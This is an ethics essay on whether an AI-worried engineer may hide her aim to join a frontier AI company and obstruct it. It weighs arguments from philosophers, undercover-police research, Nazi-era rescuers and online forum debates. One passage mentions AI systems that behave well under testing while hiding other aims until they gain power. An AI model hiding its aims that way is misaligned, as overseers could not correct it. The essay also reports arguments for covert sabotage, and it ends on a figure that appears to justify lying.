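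Singer was also asked what would happen to trust if consequentialists became common. He agreed that it might fall at first, because more people would be willing to break rules. But he thought that if nearly everyone were a utilitarian, people could trust one another to do the most good. For example, a friend might miss a meeting, but only to do something more useful.

This works only if people also agree about the facts. Mira and her interviewer could both be utilitarians who care equally about everyone's life, but he might think the project would save lives while she thinks it would end them. He could trust her to do what she believed best, but he would be foolish to hire her to build the system.

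Mira's plan probably couldn't stay exceptional. If ten engineers hid their aims as she does, companies would almost certainly discover at least one of them, on the invented numbers used earlier. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies share at least some of her fears, and someone has already discussed a plan like hers on a public forum, so she can't keep the idea secret even though she might hide her own motive. In this respect she is more like a member of Sidgwick's society of utilitarians than like the lone traveller on the bridge.

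Mira's best reply is that many people discuss such plans but very few carry them out, perhaps because most of them think it would be wrong. If so, she could rely on their scruples. She might also say that the known cases make concealment look worse than it is. When the interviewer asked Singer for a noble lie that had worked, Singer couldn't think of one on the spot, but successful ones may stay hidden, as the interviewer had suggested. But Mira would still be risking other people's reputations on a guess about how many of them reason as she does.

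### Is lying just another action?

People who share Mira's fears also debate openly how honest they should be. One LessWrong contributor argued that speaking is an action like any other, and that people should lie whenever the expected benefits outweigh the costs. Those costs include lost credibility, possible revenge and damage to any real cooperation. The contributor admitted that nobody can do this calculation, and advised readers to make up a number and act on it.

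One of the contributor's examples is a job applicant obsessed with widgets. He has many years of experience in the industry and would be a good hire, but his enthusiasm alarms interviewers, so he considers pretending to be only moderately interested. A critic observed that this may give the interviewer a more accurate idea of him than the full truth would. The company also gets a good widget designer. The example does little to justify Mira pretending to support the project, because her pretence would make the interviewer less able to judge whether to hire her.

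Some critics replied that made-up numbers are worthless. One, a rule consequentialist, wanted people to adopt rules for when they may lie and almost always make those rules public, because the rules are useful mostly when others know about them. The contributor asked for a better rule that people could apply. The critic said that no short list would do, and that people should start from obvious cases, such as telling the police the truth when it would clear an innocent friend, and work towards the difficult ones. This is slower than inventing a number, but closer to how careful people decide such things.

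Another critic's objection, which applies directly to Mira, is that warnings about AI are already hard to believe and will be harder to believe from a known liar. The contributor thought everyone should check claims rather than trust the person making them. But the company can check only Mira's degree and her code, not what she hopes will happen to the project, and a politician can't repeat every test behind an engineer's warning.

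In *Deep Honesty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aletheophile (2024) criticised the habit of choosing which truths to tell according to the effect one wants, as an act consequentialist would. Someone can do this and still have "shallow honesty", Aletheophile's term for not saying things one knows to be false. Mira does this in version C. Deep honesty means telling people what one really believes and letting them decide how to respond. To be deeply honest, Mira would have to tell the interviewer about her aim, or at least stop trying to control what he concluded.

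### When each view permits it

If Mira judges each act separately, she may hide her motive when she expects this to bring better results than applying openly or working elsewhere, even counting the harm to other applicants. This is most likely when the company rejects nearly all critics and employs few worried people, and she has no useful work to do outside it. On this view, she ought then to hide her motive, and to lie if silence won't be enough.

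If she decides by firm rules, concealment that looks slightly better on the day still needs an exception, one that she settled on before she wanted the job and would trust equally biased people to apply. Silence in version B, followed by good work and open argument, may need no exception, because applicants commonly keep their reasons private. Hooker would probably permit this too. He could allow lying or obstruction only under the rule about preventing disasters, and then only if having nearly everyone accept that the rule covers such cases would do good.

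Christiano's rule permits her silence if the company would have hired her even knowing she was the sort of person who stays silent about such an aim. A company full of worried engineers might have done so if she meant only to argue, but almost no company would have if she meant to obstruct.

Sidgwick's exception applies only if secrecy is nearly certain and very few people would imitate the act. It means Mira can't recommend her plan to anyone who might follow it, and a consequentialist who thinks she is right has a reason not to say so publicly.

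## What does a hidden role do to the person who plays it?

Even if nobody finds out why Mira took the job, she will have spent years building something she thinks could kill everyone, among people who believe she is on their side. Some philosophers think this would matter regardless of its results, because of what it does to her. Some evidence about the effects of a hidden role also comes from police officers who have lived under false identities.

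### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case of a job that conflicts with a person's convictions is in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Bernard Williams, who wrote the second half, describes George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. George's poor health rules out many jobs. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children.

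An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research faster. The older man admits he is making the offer partly because this rival's zeal alarms him.

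Utilitarians would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would probably come more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, and objects even more to how they reach it. He calls George's opposition to these weapons a commitment, something a person takes seriously enough to build a life around. Utilitarians count it as one satisfaction among many, in a total that depends partly on how zealous a stranger is. Williams thinks it absurd to expect George to set aside his convictions because other people's plans have changed that total. Doing so would cut him off from the source of his own actions, and in that sense attack his integrity, or wholeness.

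Williams's objection does not depend on George deceiving anyone. The older chemist knows what George thinks of the work, and nobody asks George to hide it. George could take the job and tell the whole laboratory that he disapproves of the work, and the objection would still apply.

Unlike George, who would be taking the job in spite of his convictions, Mira applies because of hers. Williams's objection therefore applies less to her application than to her daily work once she is hired. Doing that work well earns her a hearing, but it also brings the system she fears closer. She does it because she has calculated that her influence will outweigh the harm, which is the kind of reasoning Williams wants George to resist.

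Williams does not think that integrity always comes first. In his other example, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, though not obviously right. Mira's situation differs from Jim's, though she might say that she is in his position because everybody's life is at stake. The villagers are standing in front of Jim, begging him to accept, and Williams suggests that it may matter whether the people at risk are present or hypothetical. Jim also knows what will happen if he refuses, while Mira has much weaker evidence that she would save anyone.

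### What consequentialists reply

Williams argues that consequentialists can't come to agree with him by counting the misery George would feel in the job. If taking the job has the best results before anyone counts George's guilt, then by utilitarian standards his guilt is irrational, because he would be doing the right thing. Williams illustrates the danger of counting irrational feelings with a majority so prejudiced that they can't bear the sight of a harmless minority. If their discomfort counts, removing the minority may produce the best results overall. Utilitarians have good reason to ignore such feelings, but if they do, they should ignore George's too.

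The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* describes better replies. Some consequentialists allow people to give their own projects extra weight, or judge acts by their results without telling people to decide by calculating them. Others accept that morality sometimes requires people to sacrifice their deepest commitments, because they could prevent so much suffering. This last reply is strongest when the stakes are very high, as Mira believes they are.

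The most influential reply is that Williams confuses two versions of George. If George opposes the weapons but lets someone talk him into the job by adding up the consequences, he loses his integrity. But if his deepest commitment is to doing the most good, he keeps his integrity by taking the job, however much he hates the work. Williams points out that the aim of satisfying everyone's projects would have no content if nobody had any other projects. That shows only that utilitarianism can't be everyone's sole project, so it could still be George's.

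Mira could find out which George she resembles by imagining that she would save more lives by helping the company finish the project sooner. If she would do so willingly, her deepest commitment is to good results, and the job need not threaten her integrity. If the idea appals her, she is more like the George Williams had in mind.

### If George had to hide his views

Suppose the older chemist adds that the laboratory's director hires only enthusiasts, so George must never say what he thinks of the weapons. An open objector doing the same research could argue for a ban over lunch, ask to avoid the worst tasks, and become known as the chemist who disapproves. George has to look pleased when an experiment succeeds. Even less of what he does comes from his own convictions, so Williams's objection becomes stronger.

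The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's 1995 article *Standing for something* gives a separate reason to object. It treats integrity as a social virtue, which people show by publicly standing up for their best judgement of what is worth doing. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Calhoun writes that people who conceal their views fail to treat their own judgement as one that should matter to others, "absent a special sort of story".

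Mira will say that her case is an exception, because she hides her judgement to give it more influence. But Calhoun is concerned with people working out together what is worth doing, and Mira's colleagues can't consider or correct an opinion they have never heard. If she argues for each safety test and gives her real reasons, she shares much of her judgement, though not the conclusion she draws from it.

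Working under Stalin, the composer Dmitri Shostakovich hid irony against the regime in his music. The philosopher Stewart Sutherland thought he showed at least as much integrity as composers who worked in freedom. According to the encyclopedia, it is more plausible that he showed great strength of character but made compromises that damaged his integrity as an artist. Mira has less excuse than he had, because she can speak freely by working somewhere else.

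### Do habits of concealment spread?

Virtue ethicists since Aristotle have thought that people form their characters by what they repeatedly do. In the role, Mira would practise noticing what people want to hear, changing the subject and leaving false impressions uncorrected. At first she might feel ashamed when a colleague thanked her for her loyalty. If she felt nothing after two years, the role would have become easier, but a virtue ethicist would say she had become a worse person. She might then also find it easier to deceive people outside work, for example by hiding a debt from her husband.

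However, people can keep the parts of their lives separate. According to the encyclopedia, someone who lacks integrity in one area may still have it in others. Actors who play murderers don't usually become violent, although their audiences, unlike Mira's colleagues, know they are watching an act.

Some would argue that pretending protects a person's beliefs. Imagine that Tom joins the company with the same fears as Mira but intends to fit in. He makes friends, enjoys the work and hears far more arguments for the project than against it. Four years later he thinks the danger was exaggerated, and he can't say when he changed his mind. Mira has heard the same arguments, but because she knows she is playing a part, her beliefs haven't changed.

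This is an advantage if Mira was right when she arrived. But Tom may have learned something, and Mira has made it harder for anyone to show her that she is mistaken, so her beliefs could stay clear while the evidence changed. The encyclopedia discusses Casaubon, the scholar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who deceives himself about his great work and hides how poor his research is from his wife and others, who might have made him face the truth.

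They also might not stay clear. To be convincing, she would have to repeatedly give reasons for the project in her own words, and people who do this may come to believe what they say. *Lie to me, but at least don't bullshit* warned of something similar in people who mix truth with falsehood.

Mira could protect her beliefs without pretending. Carlsmith published his disagreements with Anthropic before he joined, so anyone, including him, can compare them with his later views. She could also write down what would make her resign and ask a friend to hold her to it. The encyclopedia retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who plans to make a fortune and give it to people in need. He expects to become less generous with age, so he asks his wife to promise that the money will go to them even if he protests. Korsgaard objects that this treats his future self as a stranger. But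 someone about to spend years among people who disagree with her has good reason to be a little wary of her future self.

### What happens to undercover police officers

The closest research to Mira's case is about undercover police officers. A 2025 review, *Mental Health Issues in Undercover Police Officers*, found only six suitable studies, from the United States, Britain, New Zealand and Canada.

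One of them, Farkas's *Stress in Undercover Policing* (1986), surveyed 82 current and former undercover officers in Honolulu about their lives before, during and after the assignment. According to the review, 44 per cent had been overly suspicious during the assignment and 39 per cent had suffered nervous tension. Problems typically began about five months in. The symptoms were linked to the length of the assignment, changes in personal relationships and being unable to talk about the work. Officers who worked alone were lonelier than those in groups. But many officers were recalling events from years earlier, and the survey could not prove what had caused their symptoms.

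In a larger study, Love, Vinson and Kaufmann compared 254 officers working undercover, 239 who used to and 578 who never had. The former undercover officers reported the most symptoms, including depression, and the most drug use and marital stress, but those still undercover reported the fewest symptoms. The harm may appear only after the role ends, or police forces may choose unusually resilient people and remove those who struggle. The study didn't follow the same officers over time, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

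In *Undercover Policing*, Macleod (1995) followed 37 randomly selected officers in New Zealand for two years after their assignments. He used clinical assessments but no standard psychological tests. According to the review, 59 per cent had no difficulty returning to ordinary life, 24 per cent needed counselling, and 60 per cent thought the experience had done them good. Some of the problems appeared more than six months later.

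Studies of undercover police have also found strain between the two roles. Pogrebin and Poole found that some officers struggled to return to their ordinary selves off duty. Curran (2020) interviewed five former officers for *An Exploration of Well-being in Former Covert and Undercover Police Officers*. They described a recurring fear of discovery, but not all of them had problems with their identity. We learn more from these studies about strain than about divided loyalty, such as whether officers came to sympathise with the people they were watching.

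Farkas found no significant difference in disciplinary offences between former undercover officers and a matched group of other officers, which counts against the idea that habits of concealment spread beyond the role. But disciplinary records would not show whether the officers had become less honest with their families.

### Testimony to the Undercover Policing Inquiry

The Undercover Policing Inquiry, a British public inquiry into police spying on political groups, has heard about harm that surveys of officers don't capture. The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics* reported that about 139 officers used false identities to monitor more than 1,000 groups, most of them left-wing, from 1968 onwards. Some officers had sexual relationships with members of these groups, and four are known or alleged to have fathered children under false names.

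The former officer Mark Jenner told the Inquiry that his conduct had been "cruel", according to the Thames Gazette's *Former officer admits misconduct in SDS undercover officer inquiry*. While married, he had a five-year relationship with a teacher known as Alison, one of the people he was supposed to monitor. Even if he had stayed clear about who he was, that would not have reduced the harm to her.

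The officers also deceived their wives. In *Ex-wives of spycops speak of 'profound ongoing psychological impact'*, Rielly reported that a barrister for three former wives said they had suffered lasting psychological harm from learning what their husbands had done. He said the unit had allegedly sought out married men because family life would keep them grounded. If so, the police foresaw the strain on the officers and relied on their wives to relieve it.

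This testimony covers some of the worst cases, was often given decades later, and can't show how common such harm was. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Counsel to the Inquiry's Closing Statement for Tranche 1* (2023) covers 56 officers who joined the Special Demonstration Squad between 1968 and 1979. The Inquiry obtained statements from 36 of them and heard 16 in person. In the *Tranche 1 Interim Report*, its chair, Mitting, declined to draw general conclusions about the unit's attitude to deceitful sexual relationships.

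### How far this applies to an engineer

Mira's role should be much less stressful than an undercover officer's, because she would use her real name, go home in the evening and have little reason to fear violence. She also wouldn't have to take part in crimes or live among criminals.

But police officers have an employer who knows what they are doing, supervisors who keep in touch with them, and an assignment that normally ends. Mira would be deceiving her employer, nobody would be responsible for checking on her, and she might stay as long as she thought she could do some good. She would share the isolation and secrecy that Farkas linked to symptoms. Telling a friend outside the company might help, but the friend would then have to keep the secret too.

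Her colleagues might become her friends too. If one of them asked her whether to turn down another job and stay on the project, she would have to answer while hiding that she wanted the project to fail. This is far less serious than what Jenner did to Alison, but in both cases someone makes personal decisions without knowing why the other person is there.

### Tempered radicals and dirty hands

Many people want to change the organisation they work for but have no hidden plan to stop its main work. The organisational researcher Debra Meyerson called them tempered radicals. They are committed to their organisation but also to values or an identity that conflict with how it runs, and they look for ways to change it without losing their place in it. Meyerson's evidence came largely from interviews, which can show how such people cope but not how often they succeed or how many gradually give up.

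An engineer who believes in the company but wants it to be much more careful could be a tempered radical, and may choose when to speak and when to keep quiet. Mira wants the company's main project dropped, so she has less in common with her colleagues and more to hide from them.

Philosophers speak of dirty hands when people do something wrong to achieve a good result. In *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher discuss AI ethicists who want to reform large technology firms and consider working for them or taking their money. Those who do get closer to power, but may strengthen the firms they criticise and lose credibility by not practising what they preach. They may also come to share the firms' outlook and spend their time on minor problems. Ethicists who stay outside keep a clearer conscience, but may have no influence.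 Sætra and colleagues want people to use both approaches, but think fundamental change requires outside pressure and government regulation.

They also warn of "ethics-washing", in which a firm uses its ethicists to show that it welcomes criticism. Mira avoids this by hiding her views, since the company can't present her as a critic if it thinks she supports it. But it can still count her as one more talented engineer who believes in the project.

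Sætra and colleagues suggest that ethicists imagine what would happen if they challenged the firms they work with. They mention Timnit Gebru, whom Google seemingly forced out after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru lost her job, but people knew what she stood for, and she then founded an independent research institute. Mira might keep her job for years by staying quiet, but she would leave with a public record of helping to build the system.

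Mira would find it particularly hard to follow the principles she argues for in AI. Many people who fear advanced AI worry that a system might behave well during testing while hiding a different aim, then pursue that aim once it had enough power. They want AI systems to be open about their aims so that people can correct them. Mira would be hiding her aim from her colleagues until she could act on it. She could reply that she means to protect them and has far less power than such a system would. But her colleagues couldn't correct her if she was wrong, because they wouldn't know what she was trying to do.

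## Does an organisation's wrongdoing release people from honesty towards it?

Some people who hid their aims from those they worked with are now considered heroes. The best-known examples come from Nazi Germany, and people who defend joining an organisation with a hidden motive are likely to cite them.

### Schindler's factories

Oskar Schindler was an unlikely rescuer. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Oskar Schindler*, he was a Nazi Party member and German spy who came to occupied Kraków in 1939 to get rich. He took over a confiscated enamelware factory and later staffed it with Jewish forced labourers because they cost less than Polish workers. Seeing how they were treated slowly changed him. In March 1943, when the Germans destroyed the Kraków ghetto and murdered many of the people still in it, he told his workers to stay at the factory overnight.

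In the autumn of 1944 Schindler moved his arms factory to Brünnlitz, in what is now Czechia, and the Germans transferred about 1,000 Jewish prisoners there. He told the authorities that the prisoners were skilled workers producing arms for the war. Two prisoners helped him invent production figures so that the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, would not close the factory. It made one wagonload of ammunition in all. More than 1,000 people survived with his help.

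Hardly anyone would say that Schindler owed the SS accurate figures. But he arrived with the motive everyone assumed he had, so he is more like Ana, the engineer who turned against her employer after years of sincere work, than like Mira, who hid her motive when she joined.

### Kurt Gerstein in the SS

Kurt Gerstein's case is much closer to Mira's. He was a mining engineer and devout Protestant who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and soon clashed with it over its interference in the churches. In 1935 he interrupted an anti-Christian play, and local Nazis beat him. The next year he sent banned church pamphlets to senior justice officials. The Gestapo arrested him, the Party expelled him, and after a second arrest in 1938 he spent time in a concentration camp.

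In March 1941 Gerstein joined the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS. He later explained that he had heard about the murder of psychiatric patients, including his sister-in-law, Bertha Ebeling, and wanted to see what was going on and tell people. The dates do not quite fit, because Ebeling died in February 1941 and Gerstein was already waiting to hear from the Waffen-SS in December 1940, as Hébert (1999) points out in *Kurt Gerstein's Actions and Intentions in Light of Three Post-War Legal Proceedings*. He may have learned of the killings earlier through his church contacts, and almost everybody who testified about his motive said that he had joined to resist. Two Gestapo men vouched for him, and he had told Party officials that he had turned away from the Confessing Church, the Protestant movement against Nazi control of the churches, and stood fully behind Hitler.

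The SS put him to work on disinfection, which used prussic acid, a poison sold as Zyklon B for killing lice. In June 1942 an officer ordered him to deliver 100 kilograms of it to a secret location. That August, at the Belzec camp in occupied Poland, he watched the SS murder a trainload of Jews with exhaust fumes from a diesel engine. The engine failed at first, and he timed the delay at 2 hours and 49 minutes while the people were locked in the gas chambers. He said afterwards that he had got the acid buried by pretending it had spoiled on the way.

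On the train back to Berlin he met a Swedish diplomat, Göran von Otter, told him everything and asked him to inform the Allies. He also tried to tell the Pope's representative in Berlin, who turned him away, and he told clergymen, a Swiss diplomat and the Dutch resistance. By his own account he informed hundreds of people. The Dutch government in exile rebuked the resistance for spreading a story it found unbelievable. Sweden passed his report to London in August 1945, three years later, when the war in Europe was over.

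Meanwhile Gerstein kept his job. In June 1943 he met the manager of Degesch, the firm that supplied Zyklon B, to arrange monthly deliveries to Auschwitz and Oranienburg. Invoices in his name account for 2,175 kilograms. He said he had diverted the gas to disinfection, but a Frankfurt court accepted only that he had destroyed two shipments, the one for Belzec and the first of the 1943 deliveries. J.H. Ubbink, a friend in the Dutch resistance, recalled that Gerstein would much rather have walked away but believed a replacement would have increased the daily murders, which is almost the same argument the older chemist used on George.

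Gerstein surrendered to the French in April 1945 and wrote down what he had seen. They charged him with murder, and in July guards found him hanged in his cell. In 1950 a German tribunal called him "an important link in the chain" of those responsible, and denied his widow a pension. It gave him some credit for his resistance but held that after Belzec he should have found a way out, since he could not stop the killing. Hébert objects that, by this reasoning, people need not resist whenever success looks unlikely, and someone who tried and failed can be judged worse than someone who never tried. His widow obtained a posthumous pardon for him in 1965, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Kurt Gerstein*. Prosecutors used his account at Nuremberg and at the trial of Adolf Eichmann.

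Gerstein gained the knowledge he had joined to get, and it helped to convict people after the war. It is hard to show that it saved anyone during the war, and some of the gas he ordered may have killed people. He was also inconsistent in judging his own position. In 1944 he wrote to his father that his responsibility was devouring him. That autumn he told his father that he had emerged with clean hands and "an angelically pure conscience".

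Hébert argues that Gerstein's good intentions seem beyond doubt but shouldn't settle the matter, because intentions are hard to prove and courts would have no common standard if they excused whatever people did for good reasons. Mira's colleagues would also struggle to judge her intentions if they found her out, since they would have only her word and her several years of work on the project to go by.

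### Why people approve of these lies

Schindler's case is easy because of several facts combined. The crimes were as grave as any in history, and he had seen them. He could not go to the police or the courts, because the state was committing the murders, and he could not safely object openly. His lie directly protected the prisoners, since honest figures would have given the SS a reason to close the camp.

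Schindler's deception would be harder to justify if one of these conditions were different. If the police in a neighbouring town would have freed the prisoners after a telephone call, he ought to have telephoned them instead of inventing figures. If he had only suspected that the SS might harm the prisoners one day, and well-informed people had disagreed about it, he would have needed a much stronger justification.

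Gerstein was less certain than Schindler when he joined, because he joined partly to find out. But he had strong evidence that people were already dying, and he had tried open protest first. The Nazis had beaten him for it, jailed him twice and thrown him out of his profession, so by 1941 he knew how the regime treated declared opponents.

Whether the work is lawful matters less than whether a person who sees something wrong can still take it to a court, a newspaper or a parliament that might act. Nazi officials, for example, acted on the orders of their state, but those orders were still criminal.

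### Does a wrongdoer lose the claim to the truth?

Benjamin Constant, Kant's opponent in the dispute about the murderer at the door, thought that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had held a similar view in the seventeenth century. On one version of this idea, people who do serious wrong forfeit that right. By that reasoning, the SS lost any right to honest figures because of what it was doing to the prisoners, so Schindler's lie did not wrong it.

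Kant replied to Constant that a right to lie would undermine contracts. Timmermann considers this argument "woefully inadequate" and adds that a scholar called Michaelis had published it before Kant, in 1750. Christopher Tollefsen, a philosopher and modern critic of Grotius, thinks it is always wrong to assert what one does not believe, because doing so damages goods such as integrity and life with other people. He and another critic, Skalko, also complain that Grotius's view is vague. Vincelette defends Grotius against both critics in *On the Warranted Falsehood, or in Defense of the Grotian Qualifier*.

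The complaint about vagueness has some force, because the theory needs to specify what a wrongdoer forfeits. A householder may tell a burglar that there is no jewellery in the house. If the same burglar answers her advertisement for a used car a month later, she may not hide its failing brakes from him. He lost his claim to the truth about the jewellery because he would have used it to rob her. On this narrower reading of the theory, which seems more plausible, people may withhold or falsify only what a wrongdoer needs for the wrong. That covers Schindler's figures but fits Mira's motive badly, since the company does not need to know her motive to build anything. It wants to know in order to decide whom to employ, which is an ordinary concern for an employer.

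Anyone applying the theory also has to decide who did the wrong. The SS officials whom Schindler deceived were helping to run the camps. Mira would be deceiving her interviewer and colleagues, who have not forfeited their claim to honesty even if an AI company's chief executive has.

It is also unclear who decides that a right has been lost. Rosebury describes the rough idea behind forfeiture in criminal law as a kind of symmetry, in which the state may rightfully harm a person who has wrongfully harmed another. Rosebury thinks it would be unfair, or at least premature, to dismiss this as disguised anger, because people who hold the view believe they are giving a serious reason. In a criminal case, though, a court hears both sides before anyone loses a right. Mira would accuse the company, judge it and benefit from the decision, and the company would not know it had been judged.

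Mira might answer that nobody needs a trial in an emergency. If a guest who has drunk too much asks for his car keys and the host says she can't find them, most people would approve of her lie, even though he hasn't hurt anyone yet. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only past crimes can justify deception. But the host doesn't need to claim that her guest has lost a right, because nobody disputes the danger and he will probably thank her in the morning. Mira's case is different because her interviewer is sober and well informed, and thinks she is wrong about the danger.

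### "They broke it first"

In the LessWrong dispute over *OpenAI employees*, the post's author responded to the claim that every contract has a hidden clause by saying that OpenAI's leaders had broken it first. The company, the author argued, began as a philanthropic project for the benefit of humanity, then turned to profit, and was now working for the military. If such a clause binds the staff, it also covered the work people had done for OpenAI under what turned out to be false pretences.

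This argument is about retaliation and does not depend on forfeiture. It would apply to any company that had broken its word, even one that had done nothing wicked. A critic in the discussion conceded the point was legitimate but wanted the broken promises set out in detail. People can write "they are bad, so let us act dishonourably" about anyone unpopular, whether or not the charge is true.

The author argued using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Typically, both score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat scores 5 and the other 0. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who always cooperates gives the other a reason to cheat every time. The author thought that people who stayed loyal to OpenAI were acting like the player who always cooperates.

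A commenter replied that real players make mistakes, which game theorists call a trembling hand. Suppose both players copy whatever the other did last, and one cheats by accident. The other cheats back in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating. Each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3, and each can truthfully say that the other keeps cheating. A second accident can leave both cheating in every round, for 1 each. To end this, one player has to let an apparent betrayal pass, even though it will feel to that player as though the other side is "betraying and betraying and betraying". The commenter warned the author, "You are not immune to corrupted hardware", meaning that human brains bias people in their own favour when they judge quarrels.

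This does not prove that OpenAI kept its promises. Its change from charity to profit is on the public record and does not look at all like an accident. But OpenAI's leaders could say that they needed the money to pursue the mission at all, and that the critics were the ones who turned on them. People in quarrels nearly always find the evidence against the other side convincing, so an employee about to retaliate should expect to find it convincing too.

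Retaliating in secret also doesn't teach a company's managers to behave better. Copying the other player's last move works because the other player sees it and learns that cheating brings retaliation. When an employee quietly works badly, the managers don't know that anyone is punishing them. Resigning with a public explanation would punish the company and tell the managers why.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to people like Ana, who were already inside the organisation. OpenAI has promised Mira nothing, except perhaps what it promised the public. She would be entering an agreement in order to break it, and justifying this because OpenAI had broken earlier agreements with someone else.

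One of the commenters argued for keeping faith even with people one despises. Anybody can be reliable towards friends, so the best evidence that someone would deal fairly with everyone is that they deal fairly with people they don't much care about. Mira will want people to believe her warnings some day, and a record of honesty towards a company she feared would help persuade them.

### How much good would it take?

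Many philosophers who think that lying is wrong in itself also think that it stops being wrong when enough is at stake, a view called threshold deontology. Below that threshold, a person must not deceive even to produce somewhat better results. The view is therefore stricter than consequentialism, which would permit a lie for a small gain, but it allows exceptions that Kant's position does not.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* gives rough estimates of how large the benefits must be to justify a harm. Based on an impression of the literature, it suggests that many people would allow a serious harm, or a violation of someone's rights, when the benefits are about 100 times larger. People who lean towards consequentialism might accept 10 times, and stricter deontologists might require more than 1,000. When the harm is only a side effect, or when the people harmed agreed to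 the risk, it suggests that 2 to 5 times may be enough.

Mira can't use the low figures, because deceiving the interviewer is her means of getting in and he has not agreed to be deceived. She would need something like the full ratio.

The guide adds that its ratios assume certainty about the harms and benefits. Suppose a lie does 1 unit of harm and would do 500 units of good if Mira were right about the company. If she were certain to be right, the lie would pass at 100 to one. If she has a one in ten chance of being right, the expected good is 50 units, which passes only at the most lenient ratio. Her figure of 500 is also probably too high, because people who compare many plans and pick the one that looks best tend to pick one whose benefits they have overestimated. 80,000 Hours recommends particular caution to anybody who would gain money, influence or status from the harmful choice, and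 a job at a frontier company would give Mira all three.

Its advice on deception is less clear-cut. The things it would rule out include fraud, covering up the misconduct of people who do important work, and dishonesty in pitching a charity or an idea, including holding back important negative information. Yet it also discusses whether someone might work on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions. It calls this a tricky case that needs a lot of thought and outside advice, but finds it plausible that the benefits could be about 100 times the harms. A worker with that plan would nearly always have to keep it from the farmer, who would regard it as very important negative information.

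One can reconcile the two. A donor who hears a dishonest pitch has done nothing wrong and relies on what the speaker says to decide where to give. The farmer is responsible for the conditions on the farm, and publicising them would leave everyone else better informed. But 80,000 Hours doesn't draw this distinction. In discussing the farm, it considers the harm to the animals but not the deception of the farmer. It would prefer a job in which the worker doesn't hurt animals directly. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the worker should say at the interview.

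The farm worker's case is also easier to justify than Mira's. The animals are suffering now, a camera can record it, and the worker needs only a year. Mira wants to change a company's decisions to prevent something that has not happened, and can't say how long that would take.

### Bok's test

Ratios are hard to apply to one's own case. The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a procedure instead, which Fullinwider paraphrases in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. Bok starts from a strong presumption against lying, because liars benefit from a practice of truth-telling that other people bear the burden of maintaining.

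Bok argues that someone tempted to lie should first ask whether there is a truthful alternative. They should then consider their relationship to the person they would deceive, the good and harm the lie would do, the arguments on both sides, and how such lies affect the general habit of honesty. Next, they should ask how their reasons would strike other reasonable people. Because it is easy to imagine a sympathetic audience, they should consult real people where they can, starting with friends and colleagues and going on to "persons of all allegiances".

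Bok describes a headhunter who checks candidates by feeding invented rumours to their referees. She tells a referee she has heard that Smith doesn't get on with her colleagues, and watches how the referee reacts. The headhunter is proud of the method and has never imagined a rival using it on her. If she did, she might see that a false rumour could cost someone a promotion even after the referee denied it.

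Liars find good reasons for their lies too easily, and the people they deceive hardly ever admit that there were any. So a lie can be justified even if the people deceived object to it, whether they are the headhunter's victims or the SS. Almost any reasonable public would accept Schindler's lies, whatever the camp commandant thought of them.

Mira has trouble with the first question because she has truthful alternatives, such as applying openly or working outside the company. If she has tried them all and failed, she still can't consult the interviewer, but she could describe her plan to an engineer at another AI company, a civil servant who regulates dangerous industries, and a patient who hopes AI will find a cure in time. If she tells only friends who already expect a catastrophe, she has not done what Bok asks.

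The LessWrong thread was an unplanned test of something similar, though with a narrower range of allegiances. Most participants took the danger from AI seriously, and several despised OpenAI's leadership. Even so, some of the sharpest objections came from people who shared the author's fear, including one who had protested outside OpenAI's offices, though a few others defended quiet non-cooperation. The group was small and self-selected, but a plan that divides the people most likely to support it will probably do worse with everyone else.

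### Which company should slow down?

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe worry that their own plans could help cause it, whereas Schindler never had to wonder whether saving his workers would help the SS.

In the same thread, one commenter argued that holding back OpenAI would make things worse. The American government was then in conflict with Anthropic. The commenter thought that if Anthropic dropped out and OpenAI fell behind, Google DeepMind or xAI would win the race to superintelligence, and trusted neither. The commenter also said that holding back OpenAI's safety research would be among the worst things anyone could do. Another reader feared that only some staff would stop working properly, which would make the systems less safe without delaying them.

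The opposing view was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are so far ahead that it would be better if any of them worked less well. Its defender compared AI to a running race in which the organisers ban two of the three fastest runners at random and should expect a slower winning time. With less pressure from rivals, Google DeepMind might also slow down or pause, as its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says he would like to do.

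The comparison with a footrace is fair as far as time goes, but runners don't hire one another's team-mates, and the result doesn't put spectators' lives at risk. One side cared most about when superintelligence arrives, and the other about who builds it. People who think all the companies' safety methods are about equally bad will want delay from any source, while those who think one company is much more careful than the rest will want it to stay in front.

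Mira would have to take a side in this dispute before she could say that her success would be good. If she stops her company's project and a more reckless rival takes the lead, she will have deceived everyone around her to bring that about. Schindler and Gerstein did not face this problem. When Schindler prevented a murder at Brünnlitz, he did not make another more likely elsewhere.

### When everyone's life is at stake

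Mira may think that all this caution misses the scale of the problem. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that by hiding her motive she could lower its probability by one in a million. That is worth

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

on average. A misleading answer at an interview is trivial in comparison, and passes even at 1,000 to one.

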